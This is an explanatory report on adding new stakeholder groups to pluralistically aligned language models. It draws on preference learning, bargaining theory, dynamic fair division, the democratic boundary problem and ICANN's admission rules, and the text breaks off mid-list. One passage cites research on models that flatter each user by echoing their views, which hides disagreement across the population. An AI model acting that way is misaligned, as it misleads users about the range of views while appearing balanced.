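# Keeping pluralistic AI alignment stable as new stakeholder groups are added

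## What pluralistic alignment is and how its groups change

Pluralistic alignment is the branch of AI alignment that tries to make one AI system serve several groups of people whose values conflict. Most of the work concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024). The literature is still small. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) surveyed work up to October 2026 and collected 70 papers on or close to the subject.

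Here, a group is a set of people whom the system should serve and whom the training method treats as one unit. Most published methods use a fixed list of groups. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, for instance, train over groups numbered 1 to K. But the list usually changes once a system is in use. A company may open its assistant to a second country, or a community that nobody surveyed may ask to be heard. The developer then has to add the new group without seriously worsening how the system serves the earlier ones.

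### How preference data trains a model

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then usually train it to imitate good answers, and after that they train it on comparisons. For each comparison, a person reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one, without having to score either. These judgments are often easier to collect than expert-written answers.

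Getting from choices to numbers takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which every answer y has a hidden score r(y), its reward, and

P(a person picks y₁ over y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / (exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂)))

The chance of each answer being chosen depends only on the gap between their scores. With no gap, each has a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%.

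In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a second network, the reward model, to produce scores that make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Its loss on each comparison is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The loss is close to zero when the chosen answer scores far above the rejected one, and it grows as the order goes wrong. The developers then adjust the language model's policy, meaning the probability it gives to each answer to each prompt, so as to maximise

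average reward − β × (distance of the policy from the reference policy)

The reference policy is the model before this stage, the distance is measured by KL divergence, and β sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from that policy.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop the reward model. The policy that maximises the expression above has an exact form: take the reference probability of each answer, multiply it by exp(r(y)/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards, this gives the reward in terms of the policy. It equals β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), with π the policy and π₀ the reference, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt and so cancels in any comparison. Putting that into the Bradley-Terry formula leaves a loss on the policy itself:

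−log σ( β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] )

This is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is larger when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. DPO is still commonly used. *WildTrace* (2026) lists it, along with imitation and reinforcement learning, among the usual stages that follow initial training, and Ramesh and colleagues build their group method on it.

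### Why pooled data favours the majority

None of these formulas includes a variable for who made the choice. If 80 of 100 raters pick answer y and 20 pick y′, the pooled data look the same as if one rater had picked y 80 times out of 100. The fitted reward gap is log 4, about 1.4, which matches the 80–20 split.

The next step introduces the distortion. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) proved that with two answers, the best policy gives each one a probability proportional to π₀(y) × p^(1/β), where p is the share of raters who prefer it. Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises p to a power between 10 and 100. At β = 0.1, odds of four to one become about a million to one, and the model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. At the same β, if ten newcomers disagreed with a hundred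 earlier raters, the model would give the newcomers' answer about once in ten billion tries.

That is the result of perfect training when the reference model favors neither answer, and a real run may not reach it. But the same direction does show up in practice. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) tracked two small models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, through DPO training and measured how far each scored the chosen answer above the rejected one. This margin rose on majority preferences, but on minority preferences it stayed below zero and fell further.

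With three or more answers, the majority's favorite may not win. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often, on average, it beats the others. The winner can therefore be an answer that hardly anyone likes. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* with three equally common types of reader. One type strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third mildly prefers medium length. DPO ranks medium first, although long and short both have a higher average reward.

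Borda count also depends on which answers the developers show the raters. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, raising one answer's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two, and more data does not fix this. Collecting data for a new group may well change the mix of answers, which can reverse the ranking for the earlier groups even if no one has changed their mind.

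Siding with the majority can improve the data when raters disagree through carelessness. That probably explains much of the disagreement in the public dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, where raters disagree with each other 37% of the time. But a pooled dataset gives no way to tell whether a rater made a mistake or holds a different view. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and hurts poorer students a great deal. Shirali and colleagues show that no method can recover the average reward across types of user from anonymous comparisons, however many there are. Recovering it requires some record of who chose what, which is the technical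 reason for keeping track of groups.

### Three aims

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pluralism in AI systems. Under Overton pluralism, the system presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. Under steerable pluralism, it answers faithfully from whatever perspective a user or operator specifies. Under distributional pluralism, it gives each answer about as often as a chosen population would.

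Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the difference with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton system would present the case for expanding them broadly, for expanding them with exemptions, and for leaving access as it is. A steerable system told to put people with limited mobility first would answer according to that priority. If the city's residents split 50, 30 and 20 per cent over the three positions, a distributional system would give the three answers in those proportions.

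Adding a group affects the three kinds of pluralism differently. An Overton system needs to include at most one more view in its answers. A steerable system needs one more perspective, which in principle can be added without changing the others. In a distributional system, the shares must sum to one, so any share given to the new group reduces the share of at least one existing group. The same tradeoff arises whenever a system must take a single action or have a single default, whichever kind of pluralism its developers intended.

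Standard alignment training seems to move models away from the distributional aim. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' survey answers with people's, before and after this training, on a scale where zero means identical. Gemma 7B's distance from American respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52, and the distance also grew for nearly every other model they tested. They call the evidence initial, and the models are now old, but the results fit the theory.

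In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) point out that all three aims describe a set of answers, whereas each user sees only one conversation. A model that agrees with whoever is talking could look balanced across the population even though no user ever hears another view. Because of this gap, a good fit to a new group's opinions is weak evidence of fair treatment if the model is merely repeating members' own views back to them.

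### Four ways the groups can change

The distributional aim gives a compact way to tell the possible changes apart. If the groups do not overlap and between them cover everyone, Wu and Bodhwani write the population's answers as a weighted mixture:

P(y) = w₁P₁(y) + w₂P₂(y) + … + w_KP_K(y)

Here P₁(y) is how often members of group 1 give answer y, w₁ is that group's share of the population, and so on.

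Admitting a new group adds a term and shrinks the earlier groups' shares. When an existing group grows, the shares change but the list of groups does not. A split replaces one term with two, and a merger does the reverse. When a group's values shift, only its P changes.

Splitting a group in two can change the system's behaviour even if the people and their preferences stay the same. If the developer weights both halves by size, the split does not change the mixture. But it can change the result of a rule that treats groups as units, such as the worst-case rule, which makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. One half may have been dissatisfied before the split, but this was hidden because the group as a whole was satisfied.

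*Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) distinguishes three ways in which time matters to pluralistic alignment. First, a group's preferences can change. Second, people can have preferences about the order of events, such as dessert after the main course. Third, a system that cannot satisfy everyone with one decision may still do so by serving different people at different times, which the paper calls temporal pluralism. In its simplest form, temporal pluralism comes close to the distributional aim, with each group getting its way a fair fraction of the time.

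Their example is an assistant that books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. It keeps a tally of how often each friend has had their preferred kind of food, and an evaluator checks the tallies after every ten dinners. The score is the product of all the tallies at all the checkpoints, so it is zero if any friend has a tally of zero at any checkpoint. This definition assumes a fixed number of people. If a sixth friend joins after thirty dinners and is given zeros for the first three checkpoints, the score will stay at zero however well the assistant does from then on. Somebody therefore has to decide which past tallies to assign to a newcomer.

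Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, consider a similar case. Alice is alone for ten rounds and collects everything, then Bob joins at round eleven. If a rule counts all past gains and favours whoever has least, Alice gets nothing more until Bob has caught up. Kumar and Yeoh suggest this could be unfair to Alice, since her early gains took nothing from Bob. A rule that ignores past gains never makes up the difference. They propose discounting past gains by multiplying the old tally by a factor below one each round. If Alice gained 1 per round, her tally when Bob arrives is 10 without discounting and about 6.5 with a factor of 0.9, so Bob still gets some catching up, but less. The fairness of this seems to depend on whether Bob was absent for those ten rounds or shut out of them, which the tally doesn't record.

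Value shift is hard to measure. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in several sessions over up to two weeks, including the same six cases each time. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answer to a repeated case between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average, and more often when the case was hard. Some had simplified how they decided, while others just wavered. A developer who compares an earlier group's answers before and after admitting a new group should expect about this much change even if the new group had no effect.

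From here on, this report covers how groups are admitted, grow, split and merge. It discusses value shift only where one method handles both changing values and newcomers. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes such a method, meant to keep a system from locking in the values of the time it was created, as an AI aligned in 1956 would have done. The method collects comparisons from new participants and adds a small model of each participant to a voting jury. The procedure is the same whether the participants are a later generation of the original population or people who were previously left out.

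### A running example

Suppose a developer must choose one policy setting, a number x between 0 and 1, such as the probability that an assistant adds a health warning when someone asks about alcohol. The system serves a hundred people in three groups. Each group's loss is the squared distance between x and the value it prefers, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss. Then a fourth group, D, with ten people, asks to join.

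| Group | People | Wants x to be | Loss if x were 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| B | 35 | 0.4 | 0.00 |
| C | 25 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| D (new) | 10 | 0.9 | 0.25 |

The value 0.4 only illustrates how the losses work. Moving x from 0.4 to 0.5 would cut D's loss from 0.25 to 0.16 and C's to zero, while A's would rise from 0.04 to 0.09 and B's from zero to 0.01. D makes up 9% of the enlarged population and wants a value well outside the earlier groups' range of 0.2 to 0.5. A group that is both small and far from the others is difficult to accommodate because a rule that minimises the average loss, weighted by group size, would move x only a little for D's ten people, while a rule that prioritises the worst-off group would move it much further.

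The example leaves out much of what makes the real task hard. In the example, everyone within a group agrees, the developer knows exactly what each group wants instead of estimating it from noisy comparisons, and a loss of 0.04 means the same to A and D.

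## Deciding what should stay stable when a group joins

Suppose the developer in the running example promises groups A, B and C that the system will stay stable when D joins. The developer can hardly promise that nothing will change, because D would then get only what the system already happened to give it. Economists have studied weaker promises since at least the early 1980s, mostly about land, cakes and computer memory rather than AI policies, and have made them precise enough to check.

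### What a developer could promise

The promises are easiest to compare when the groups share something countable. Suppose a developer buys 100 hours of annotators' time a month for an assistant that Danish and Icelandic speakers use. The more hours a group gets, the better the developer can learn what its members want. Each group has 50 hours when Norwegian speakers join, and the budget stays at 100.

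Population monotonicity means that no earlier group gains when a group joins and resources stay fixed. Cutting the Danish and Icelandic groups to 30 hours each and giving the Norwegians 40 satisfies it. Raising the Danish group to 55, cutting the Icelandic group to 15 and giving the Norwegians 30 violates it, because the Danish group gains. The condition is based on solidarity, which Thomson (2007) describes in *Fair Allocation Rules* as the principle that if circumstances change and nobody in a group of people is responsible, either all of them should end up at least as well off as before, or all of them at most as well off. The condition is weaker than it sounds, because it would also permit 50 hours for the Danish group, none for the Icelandic group and 50 for the Norwegians, since no earlier group gained.

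Coherence, which economists usually call consistency, means that a rule applied to only part of a division should divide that part the same way as before. Suppose the three groups get 50, 30 and 20 hours in proportion to their numbers. If the last group is set aside with its 20 hours, dividing the other 80 in proportion gives 50 and 30 again. A rule that gives the largest group half and splits the rest equally isn't coherent. It gives the three groups 50, 25 and 25 hours, but when applied to the first two groups and their 75 hours, it gives them 37.5 each. The US organ-transplant network once ranked patients by a rule that wasn't coherent. Part of a patient's score depended on what fraction of the others had waited less time, so when one patient received an organ and left the list, the order of those remaining could reverse.

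Segal-Halevi and Sziklai (2015), in *Monotonicity and Competitive Equilibrium in Cake-cutting*, distinguish coherence from population monotonicity. Coherence is tested by having a party leave with its share, whereas population monotonicity is tested by having the party leave its share behind. Coherence therefore matters most when a new group brings its own resources and the earlier groups expect their shares to stay the same. The "new states paradox" in the allocation of parliamentary seats violates that expectation.

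*A New Approach to Fair Distribution of Welfare* (Babaioff and Feige, 2019) describes a similar problem among three students renting a flat. Two want the same room, and the third wants a room that neither of the others values. The students use side payments so that nobody would rather have another's room and payment. If the two rivals settle between themselves, the third student receives nothing, but if all three settle together, the third receives about a third of the disputed room's value despite having no part in the dispute. Similarly, a new group might ask an AI system only about subjects no earlier group raises, yet its arrival could still change the answers the earlier groups get.

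The developer could also guarantee each earlier group a minimum share of its old hours. If that minimum is 60%, the Danish and Icelandic groups each keep at least 30 hours and the Norwegians can have at most 40. Or the developer could limit how many groups lose hours when a new one joins. If the limit is one, the Danish group might keep its 50 hours while the Icelandic group gives half of its hours to the Norwegians.

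### Bargaining when the number of parties varies

Bargaining theory gives a systematic way to see which of these promises fit together. It describes each available option by a list of utilities, one for each party, measured from what the parties would get if they failed to agree. For an AI system, that zero point might be the model before preference training. The options include lotteries between other options. A solution is a rule that picks one option from any such set, and three solutions dominate the literature:

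- The Nash solution picks the option with the largest product of utilities.
- The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives every party the same fraction of the most it could get in any option, and makes that fraction as large as possible.
- The egalitarian solution gives every party the same utility, and makes that utility as large as possible. It is a close relative of the worst-case rule.

Suppose the Icelandic group is short of annotators and can use at most 50 hours a month, while either of the other groups could use all 100. If utility equals hours, the Nash and egalitarian solutions both give the first two groups 50 hours each, and all three groups 33.3 each once the Norwegians join. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives every group the same share of its maximum. With two groups that share is two-thirds, so the Icelandic group gets 33.3 hours and the other gets 66.7. With three groups it is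 40%, so the Icelandic group gets 20 hours and the others get 40 each.

The egalitarian solution depends on the units. If an hour were worth twice as much to the Icelandic group, the egalitarian split between the first two groups would move to 66.7 and 33.3, while the other two solutions would not change. This matters for AI because the scale of a fitted reward partly reflects how consistently people choose. In the Bradley-Terry model, a group whose raters choose carelessly gets smaller gaps between its rewards, and an egalitarian rule would treat those gaps as weaker preferences.

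Thomson (1983), in *The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population*, proved that only the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution meets five conditions together:

- no available option is better for everyone;
- the parties' names don't matter;
- the units of utility don't matter;
- a small change in the options doesn't make the outcome jump;
- the solution is population monotonic.

The theorem assumes that the newcomer has a right to a share. *Population Monotonicity and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (1989), a chapter of a book by Thomson and Lensberg, treats the new party's claims as no less legitimate than anyone else's.

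In a companion result, Thomson replaced the condition on units with "contraction independence", which requires the choice to stay the same if some options disappear but the chosen one remains. Population monotonicity then leads to the egalitarian solution. In the annotator example, if the Icelandic group's limit falls from 100 hours to 50, an even split is still possible, so contraction independence keeps it. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution cuts the group to 33.3 hours. Thomson (2022) notes in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* that Luce and Raiffa objected to contraction independence in 1957 because the lost options may all have favoured one party, which could be a reason to adjust the outcome.

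Lensberg's theorem concerns the Nash solution, which Nash himself derived using contraction independence. *Stability and the Nash solution* (1989), from the same book, replaces that condition with consistency, which requires that if some parties are held at the utilities they received, the solution gives the others what they already have. Together with standard conditions, consistency singles out the Nash solution. *Reconciling Consistency and Continuity* (Thomson, 2020) adds that the result still holds when the number of possible parties is capped, as long as the cap is at least three.

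Kalai-Smorodinsky is not consistent. If the Norwegian group keeps its 40 hours, 60 remain. The Danish group could now use at most 60 and the Icelandic group 50, so they get 32.7 and 27.3 hours, the same fraction of their maximums, instead of 40 and 20. Thomson's 1983 theorem shows that Kalai-Smorodinsky is the only population monotonic rule that meets his other conditions, so no rule that meets those conditions can be both population monotonic and consistent. A developer who wants both properties can use the egalitarian solution, provided no group can gain without another losing, but then has to defend a common unit of utility for all the groups.

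### When a newcomer helps an earlier group

Under the Nash solution, an existing group can gain when a new one joins. In an example adapted from Thomson's 2020 paper, an assistant answers in bullet points in a share t of conversations and in prose in the rest. One group likes bullet points, another likes prose, and each group's utility is the share of conversations that use its preferred format. The Nash solution maximises the product of the utilities, t(1 − t), so t = 1/2. If a third group that also likes bullet points joins, the product becomes t²(1 − t), which is largest at t = 2/3. The first group's utility rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the prose group's falls to 1/3. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions, t stays at 1/2.

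The Nash solution may be right here, since two of the three groups now want bullet points and two-thirds of the answers use them. But the result would be the same if the first group merely split into two identical halves, so a group could gain by presenting itself as several. The other two solutions remove that incentive but ignore how many groups want the same thing.

Population monotonicity suits resources that one party uses up at another's expense. A shared AI policy is different because a change made for one group can also benefit another. In the running example, raising x slightly from 0.4 for D would also benefit C. A strict ban on gains by earlier groups would rule out that change, even though C's gain harms nobody. For a shared policy, it probably makes more sense to limit how much earlier groups can lose than to restrict who gains.

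The Nash solution does better in cake-cutting, the standard model of dividing something like land or time among people who value different parts of it. Nobody benefits from another person's piece, so a newcomer can't be an ally in the same way. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai proved that when the value of a piece is the sum of the values of its parts, the Nash solution, which maximises the product of utilities, is population monotonic. It is also envy-free, meaning that nobody prefers someone else's piece.

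The result depends on letting people have scattered pieces. In *Resource-monotonicity and Population-monotonicity in Connected Cake-cutting*, Segal-Halevi and Sziklai (2017) require each person to get one connected piece, as a builder might need a single plot. They proved that, under this requirement, no population-monotonic rule can always give each of n people at least 1/n of the cake by their own valuation and also leave no way to help someone without hurting anyone else. They recommend giving everyone the same fraction of the value they place on the whole cake, and making that fraction as large as possible. This rule, essentially the Kalai-Smorodinsky idea, is population monotonic and gives everyone at least 1/n, but it may leave some ways to help one person without hurting another.

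### How much an earlier group can keep

If three groups each hold a third of something and a fourth joins on equal terms, each of the three must drop to a quarter. Keeping one of them at a third leaves the other three with two-ninths each, less than a quarter. So in general, an earlier group's outcome can't stay the same if the newcomer is treated equally.

There are exceptions, such as when some of the resource was idle, the newcomer likes what the system already does, or the newcomer brings its own resources. Thomson (2009), in *Axiomatic theory of bargaining with a variable population*, studies arrivals with fixed resources because that case is revealing, and doesn't claim that newcomers never bring resources.

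*Redividing the Cake* (Segal-Halevi, 2016) examines the compromise between protecting existing holders and guaranteeing everyone a share. Let w be the fraction of their old value that each holder keeps, and let r be the fraction of an equal share (1/n of the total for n people) that everyone is sure to get. Both guarantees can always be met if r + w is at most 1, but may be impossible to meet together if the sum is higher. For example, suppose one landowner holds everything, three landless people have claims, and both fractions are 0.6. Each claimant is due 0.6 × 1/4, or 15%, so the three are due 45% in total. That leaves the landowner with 55%, less than the promised 60%.

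The method for reaching the limit is simple when both fractions are a half. It starts with a fair division drawn up alongside the old one. Wherever the fair division would move a plot from one person to another, the old holder cuts the plot into two parts that they value equally, and the recipient takes the part they prefer. Everyone ends up with at least half the value of their old share plus half the value of their fair share. An AI developer could similarly use the old policy in half of all conversations and a fair one in the other half. That works if the groups care about averages, but users may dislike an assistant whose manner changes from one conversation to the next.

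Segal-Halevi shows that if everyone must receive a single connected piece, it isn't always possible to let every existing holder keep a fixed positive fraction of their old value while giving everyone a fixed positive fraction of an equal share. It is still possible to protect most holders. For example, at least two-thirds of them can keep at least a third of their old value while everyone gets at least a third of an equal share. A developer who has to pick one default and can't mix policies may face a similar constraint.

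A floor can be set without reference to the past. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution guarantees each of n parties at least 1/n of the most it could get, because the parties could always draw lots for who decides everything. The Nash solution gives the same guarantee. Each time a party joins, this floor drops from 1/n to 1/(n + 1) for everyone, regardless of who came first. The egalitarian solution has no such floor, since one party that is very hard to please can keep all the others near zero.

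### Disturbing only a few groups at a time

In *Dynamic Fair Division with Minimal Disruptions* (2015), Friedman, Psomas and Vardi studied what happens if an arrival may reduce the shares of only a few earlier holders. Their main application was computing systems, where taking memory from a running job disrupts it. They measured fairness as the smallest share divided by an equal share, at the worst moment in the whole sequence.

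The journal version, *Dynamic Fair Resource Division* (Vardi, Psomas and Friedman, 2022), starts with an example in which three users arrive in turn and each arrival allows one cut. The obvious method is to halve the largest share each time, which leads to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the smallest share is three-quarters of an equal one. A slightly less equal split between the first two users makes the three-way split fairer. The first two users get 4/7 and 3/7, and when the third arrives, the larger share is cut to 2/7 and the newcomer gets 2/7. Nobody ever has less than 6/7 of an equal share.

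In general, the algorithm gives the t-th user a fraction σ/t of the resource and cuts the d largest shares to the same size. The best σ that works for any number of users is

σ = 1 / ((d + 1) ln((d + 1)/d))

which is 0.72 for one cut per arrival, 0.82 for two and 0.91 for five. Size hardly matters: with one cut per arrival the guarantee is 0.727 for a hundred users and 0.721 for a billion.

Cuts can also be much rarer than arrivals. In *Controlled Dynamic Fair Division* (2017), the same researchers showed that fairness falls only logarithmically with the longest run of arrivals without a cut. One cut every 20,000 arrivals still leaves everyone with at least a tenth of an equal share. Some of the resource must sit idle, though, because a newcomer would get nothing if earlier users held everything and none of them could lose any. With no cuts and at most ten users, the developer could give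 34% of the resource to the first user, 17% to the second, 11% to the third and so on, so that everyone gets about a third of an equal share. Kash, Procaccia and Shah, in *No Agent Left Behind*, also avoided cuts when dividing several resources at once, by holding some back for later arrivals.

Groups usually differ in size, though, and one large arrival can shrink everyone's fair share at once. *Dynamic Weighted Fairness with Minimal Disruptions* (Im, Moseley and colleagues, 2020) therefore counts how often each job's share changes over the whole sequence of arrivals, where a job's fair share is proportional to its weight. In a hard case, each new job weighs twice as much as the last, so every arrival roughly halves all the earlier fair shares. Adjusting every share each time would take on the order of n² changes for n jobs. Their algorithm instead lowers shares through a few widely spaced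 levels, and lets a job keep a share that is somewhat too large until its fair share reaches the next level.

This keeps every job within a constant factor of its fair share, while the number of changes per job grows like log\* n, the number of times one must take the logarithm of n to reach 1. In base 2, log\* n is only 4 for n = 65,536. For any fair-share rule under which an arrival never raises anyone else's share, the number of changes grows like log n. Departures make the worst case much worse, but if the weights are assigned to jobs at random, five expected changes per arrival or departure are enough to give every job at least a quarter of its fair share. An AI developer is likely to have dozens of groups, not millions, so the constants that these growth rates leave out may matter more than the rates.

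All of this assumes that each holder has a separate share. That assumption holds fairly well for annotators' hours, or for a separate add-on for each group. Retraining one shared model can change the answers every group gets, so a limit on the number of groups disturbed may be impossible to keep.

### Whether arriving first should count

Segal-Halevi gives three kinds of reason for protecting existing holders. In cloud computing, interrupting them wastes work. When a regulator wants to reassign broadcasters' radio frequencies, the reason is economic. In land reform it is political, because the government may need the landowners' consent. Each reason has a rough parallel in AI. People build routines and products around how an assistant behaves, and groups may stop supplying data if admitting each new group can undo what they agreed to.

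These are reasons for caution about change, but they don't show that the earlier groups deserve more. In Segal-Halevi's account, landowners who expect a revolt to succeed with probability 1 − w will accept a reform that lets them keep a fraction w of their land, so a floor set that way reflects their bargaining power. Such a floor also protects whoever had the most. If one person owns all the land and 99 others have claims, a floor of one half leaves the owner with at least half the land and the others with about 0.5% each.

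In AI, the order in which groups join often depends on which market a company entered first or whom it found easiest to survey. If two developers add the same groups in different orders and end up treating them differently, the difference is hard to justify to the groups that were treated worse. The disruption limits also make the outcome depend on order. In the three-user example, the second user to arrive always gets a final share of 3/7, and the other two get 2/7 each.

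It seems that the order in which groups join shouldn't affect the final outcome, but that existing groups' expectations should be protected during the transition. A developer can do both by choosing an outcome that doesn't depend on who came first, and using temporary floors or disruption limits to slow the move towards it. The exception is a group that gave something up in return for a lasting promise, because it has a claim that the others lack.

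The table compares the methods for n groups. "Best" is the most a group could get in any available option.

| Method | Can an earlier group gain from an arrival? | Coherent? | Guaranteed minimum for each group | Earlier groups that may lose at one arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Yes, but not in cake-cutting with additive values and scattered pieces | Yes | 1/n of its best | All |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | No | No | 1/n of its best | All |
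| Egalitarian | No | Yes, if no group can gain without another losing | The same utility as every other group | All |
| Mixing old and fair divisions (Segal-Halevi) | Yes, if it had less than a fair share | Not applicable | 1 − r of its old value, and r/n of the whole | All |
| Limited disruption (Vardi and colleagues) | Not in the basic algorithm | No | 0.72/n of the whole with one cut per arrival, 0.91/n with five | The number the developer sets |

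## Deciding which groups join, and who decides

All the promises discussed so far presuppose that group D may join. Someone has to decide whether it may, and the obvious method, a vote, raises the question of who may vote. If only groups A, B and C vote on D's application, the people with the most at stake have no say, but if D votes too, the developer has already treated it as a member.

### The boundary problem

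Political theorists call the question of who should be included in a democratic decision the boundary problem, after Frederick Whelan's *Prologue: Democratic Theory and the Boundary Problem* (1983). Every vote needs an electorate, and a vote on who belongs to that electorate needs an earlier one, whose membership is just as open to dispute, without end. Whelan concluded that democratic procedures can't settle their own boundaries, which have to come from elsewhere, such as history or prior agreement.

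The economist Joseph Schumpeter proposed in 1942 that every people be left to define itself. Robert Dahl objected in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) that a ruling party could then declare itself the whole people and call its internal votes democracy. A developer who surveys three groups and then asks those three whether the list is complete has the same problem on a smaller scale.

Dahl had earlier argued, in *After the Revolution?* (1970), that everyone affected by a decision should have a right to take part in making it. By this principle, D qualifies if the value of x matters to its members, even if nobody has surveyed them. Whelan pointed out that different decisions affect different people, so each would need its own electorate. Someone would also have to decide who was affected before any vote could start, and people often disagree about that.

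Robert Goodin added a logical difficulty in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). Whom a decision affects can depend on its outcome, but the outcome depends on who votes, so it can't also determine who should vote. Suppose Danish and Icelandic speakers decide whether an assistant should also work in Greenlandic. Choosing yes would affect Greenlandic speakers, but if the voters choose no, they can argue that nothing has changed for Greenlandic speakers, who therefore had no claim to a vote. Goodin proposed including everyone whom any possible decision might affect. Since almost anything could go on an agenda, that would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. Goodin accepted this in principle, and suggested that smaller electorates should at least face limits on what they may do to outsiders, or owe them compensation.

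The main rival principle gives a vote to people whom a decision binds, not to those it merely affects. By 1989 Dahl had moved to a version of this that included all adults subject to the laws, except people passing through and those shown to be mentally incapable. A list of those bound is shorter and easier to check than a list of those affected, but people still dispute who belongs on it. Arash Abizadeh argued in 2008 that a state's border controls coerce foreigners too, so foreigners should have a say over them.

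Very different groups of people would have a claim over an AI system under the two principles. A consumer chatbot's answers bind hardly anyone, so almost nobody would have a claim under the second principle. If a benefits office uses the same model to screen applications, every applicant has a claim, including those who have never used a chatbot. Many more people would have a claim under the affected-interests principle in both cases. For example, the families of people who ask the chatbot about alcohol could claim a say over x.

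Groups can also be affected to different degrees. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. A developer could then admit a slightly affected group without giving it an equal voice, but someone would still have to measure the stakes.

Neither principle gives a developer a complete list of groups. For now, Whelan's regress usually stops at the company, which owns the model and can choose the groups as it likes. So the procedure probably matters more, because the groups can't appeal to an electorate that chose it.

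### When members vote on new members

Economists have studied the narrower question of what happens when current members decide who joins. *Voting for Voters* (Salvador Barberà, Michael Maschler and Jonathan Shalev, 2001) models a society that lasts a fixed number of periods and holds an election at the start of each. A single member's vote is enough to admit a candidate, and members care about whom they share the society with. The paper shows that members may do better by delaying a vote for a friend, and sometimes by voting for an enemy, because each new member also gets a vote.

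This can keep out a harmless group. Suppose Danish and Icelandic speakers share 100 hours of annotators' time a month, 50 each, and either can admit a new group. Swedish speakers in Sweden apply and would bring 50 hours of their own. Each group would still get 50 hours, so neither founding group seems to have a reason to object.

But Swedish speakers in Finland also want to join, and they would bring no hours. If they joined, four groups would share 150 hours and get 37.5 each. Suppose each hour spent on Finland's Swedish speakers is worth half an hour to those in Sweden, because the dialects are close. The group from Sweden would then have the equivalent of 56.25 hours, more than the 50 it would have otherwise, so it would vote to admit the group from Finland. Each founder would fall from 50 hours to 37.5. If the founders foresee this, they will turn down the group from Sweden, even though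 admitting that group alone would not harm them.

The answer also depends on timing. If admissions close after two more rounds, the founders can safely admit the group from Sweden in the last round, when it can no longer admit anyone else. This is one reason voters may postpone admitting a group they like.

Under majority rule, one new group matters mainly when the earlier groups are divided. Suppose four groups split two to two over an applicant, so the applicant is rejected. A fifth group that favours the applicant would make the vote three to two, and the applicant would get in. The two opponents therefore have a reason to vote against the fifth group, and they can keep it out because it needs three of the four votes.

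Kevin Roberts studied admission by majority vote in *Dynamic Voting in Clubs* (1999). He ranked people by how large a club they prefer, so that each round of admissions brings in people who want a larger club than the existing members do. The club can stop growing at a size that its median member thinks is too small. That member would like to admit one more person, but knows that doing so would shift the majority towards people who want a much larger club.

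Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin generalised the argument in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012). Their method works backwards from arrangements that nobody with the power to change them wants to leave. For example, an elite that rules alone might prefer to share power with the middle class. But once the middle class had power, it would extend the vote to everybody, which is the elite's worst outcome. Power-sharing would therefore lead to full democracy, which is stable, so the elite keeps ruling alone even if everyone would prefer power-sharing to the elite's rule.

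These refusals depend on the newcomer being unable to make a binding promise. If the rule in the Nordic example required two votes, or if the group from Sweden had no vote on admissions for a while, the founders would lose their reason to refuse. The developer could also fix the full list of future members at the start, although nobody can foresee every group. Most developers don't let existing groups vote on new ones, so the models apply directly only to those who hand that decision to a council. But a developer who decides alone can reason the same way and reject a group because others would cite its admission as a precedent.

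### Two stages at ICANN

ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, has one of the more detailed admission procedures. Its policy body for generic domains such as .com is the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO). Participants there belong to constituencies, which sit inside larger stakeholder groups. The ICANN board adopted a two-stage process for new constituencies in June 2011, and ICANN's *Recommendations 24/25*, a working group's report from 2017, reproduces the rules:

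1. The applicants explain their purpose, how they differ from existing constituencies and whom they would represent. They need letters of support from at least 16 unrelated organisations or 35 individuals, spread over at least four of ICANN's five world regions.
2. Staff publish the application for 30 days of public comment.
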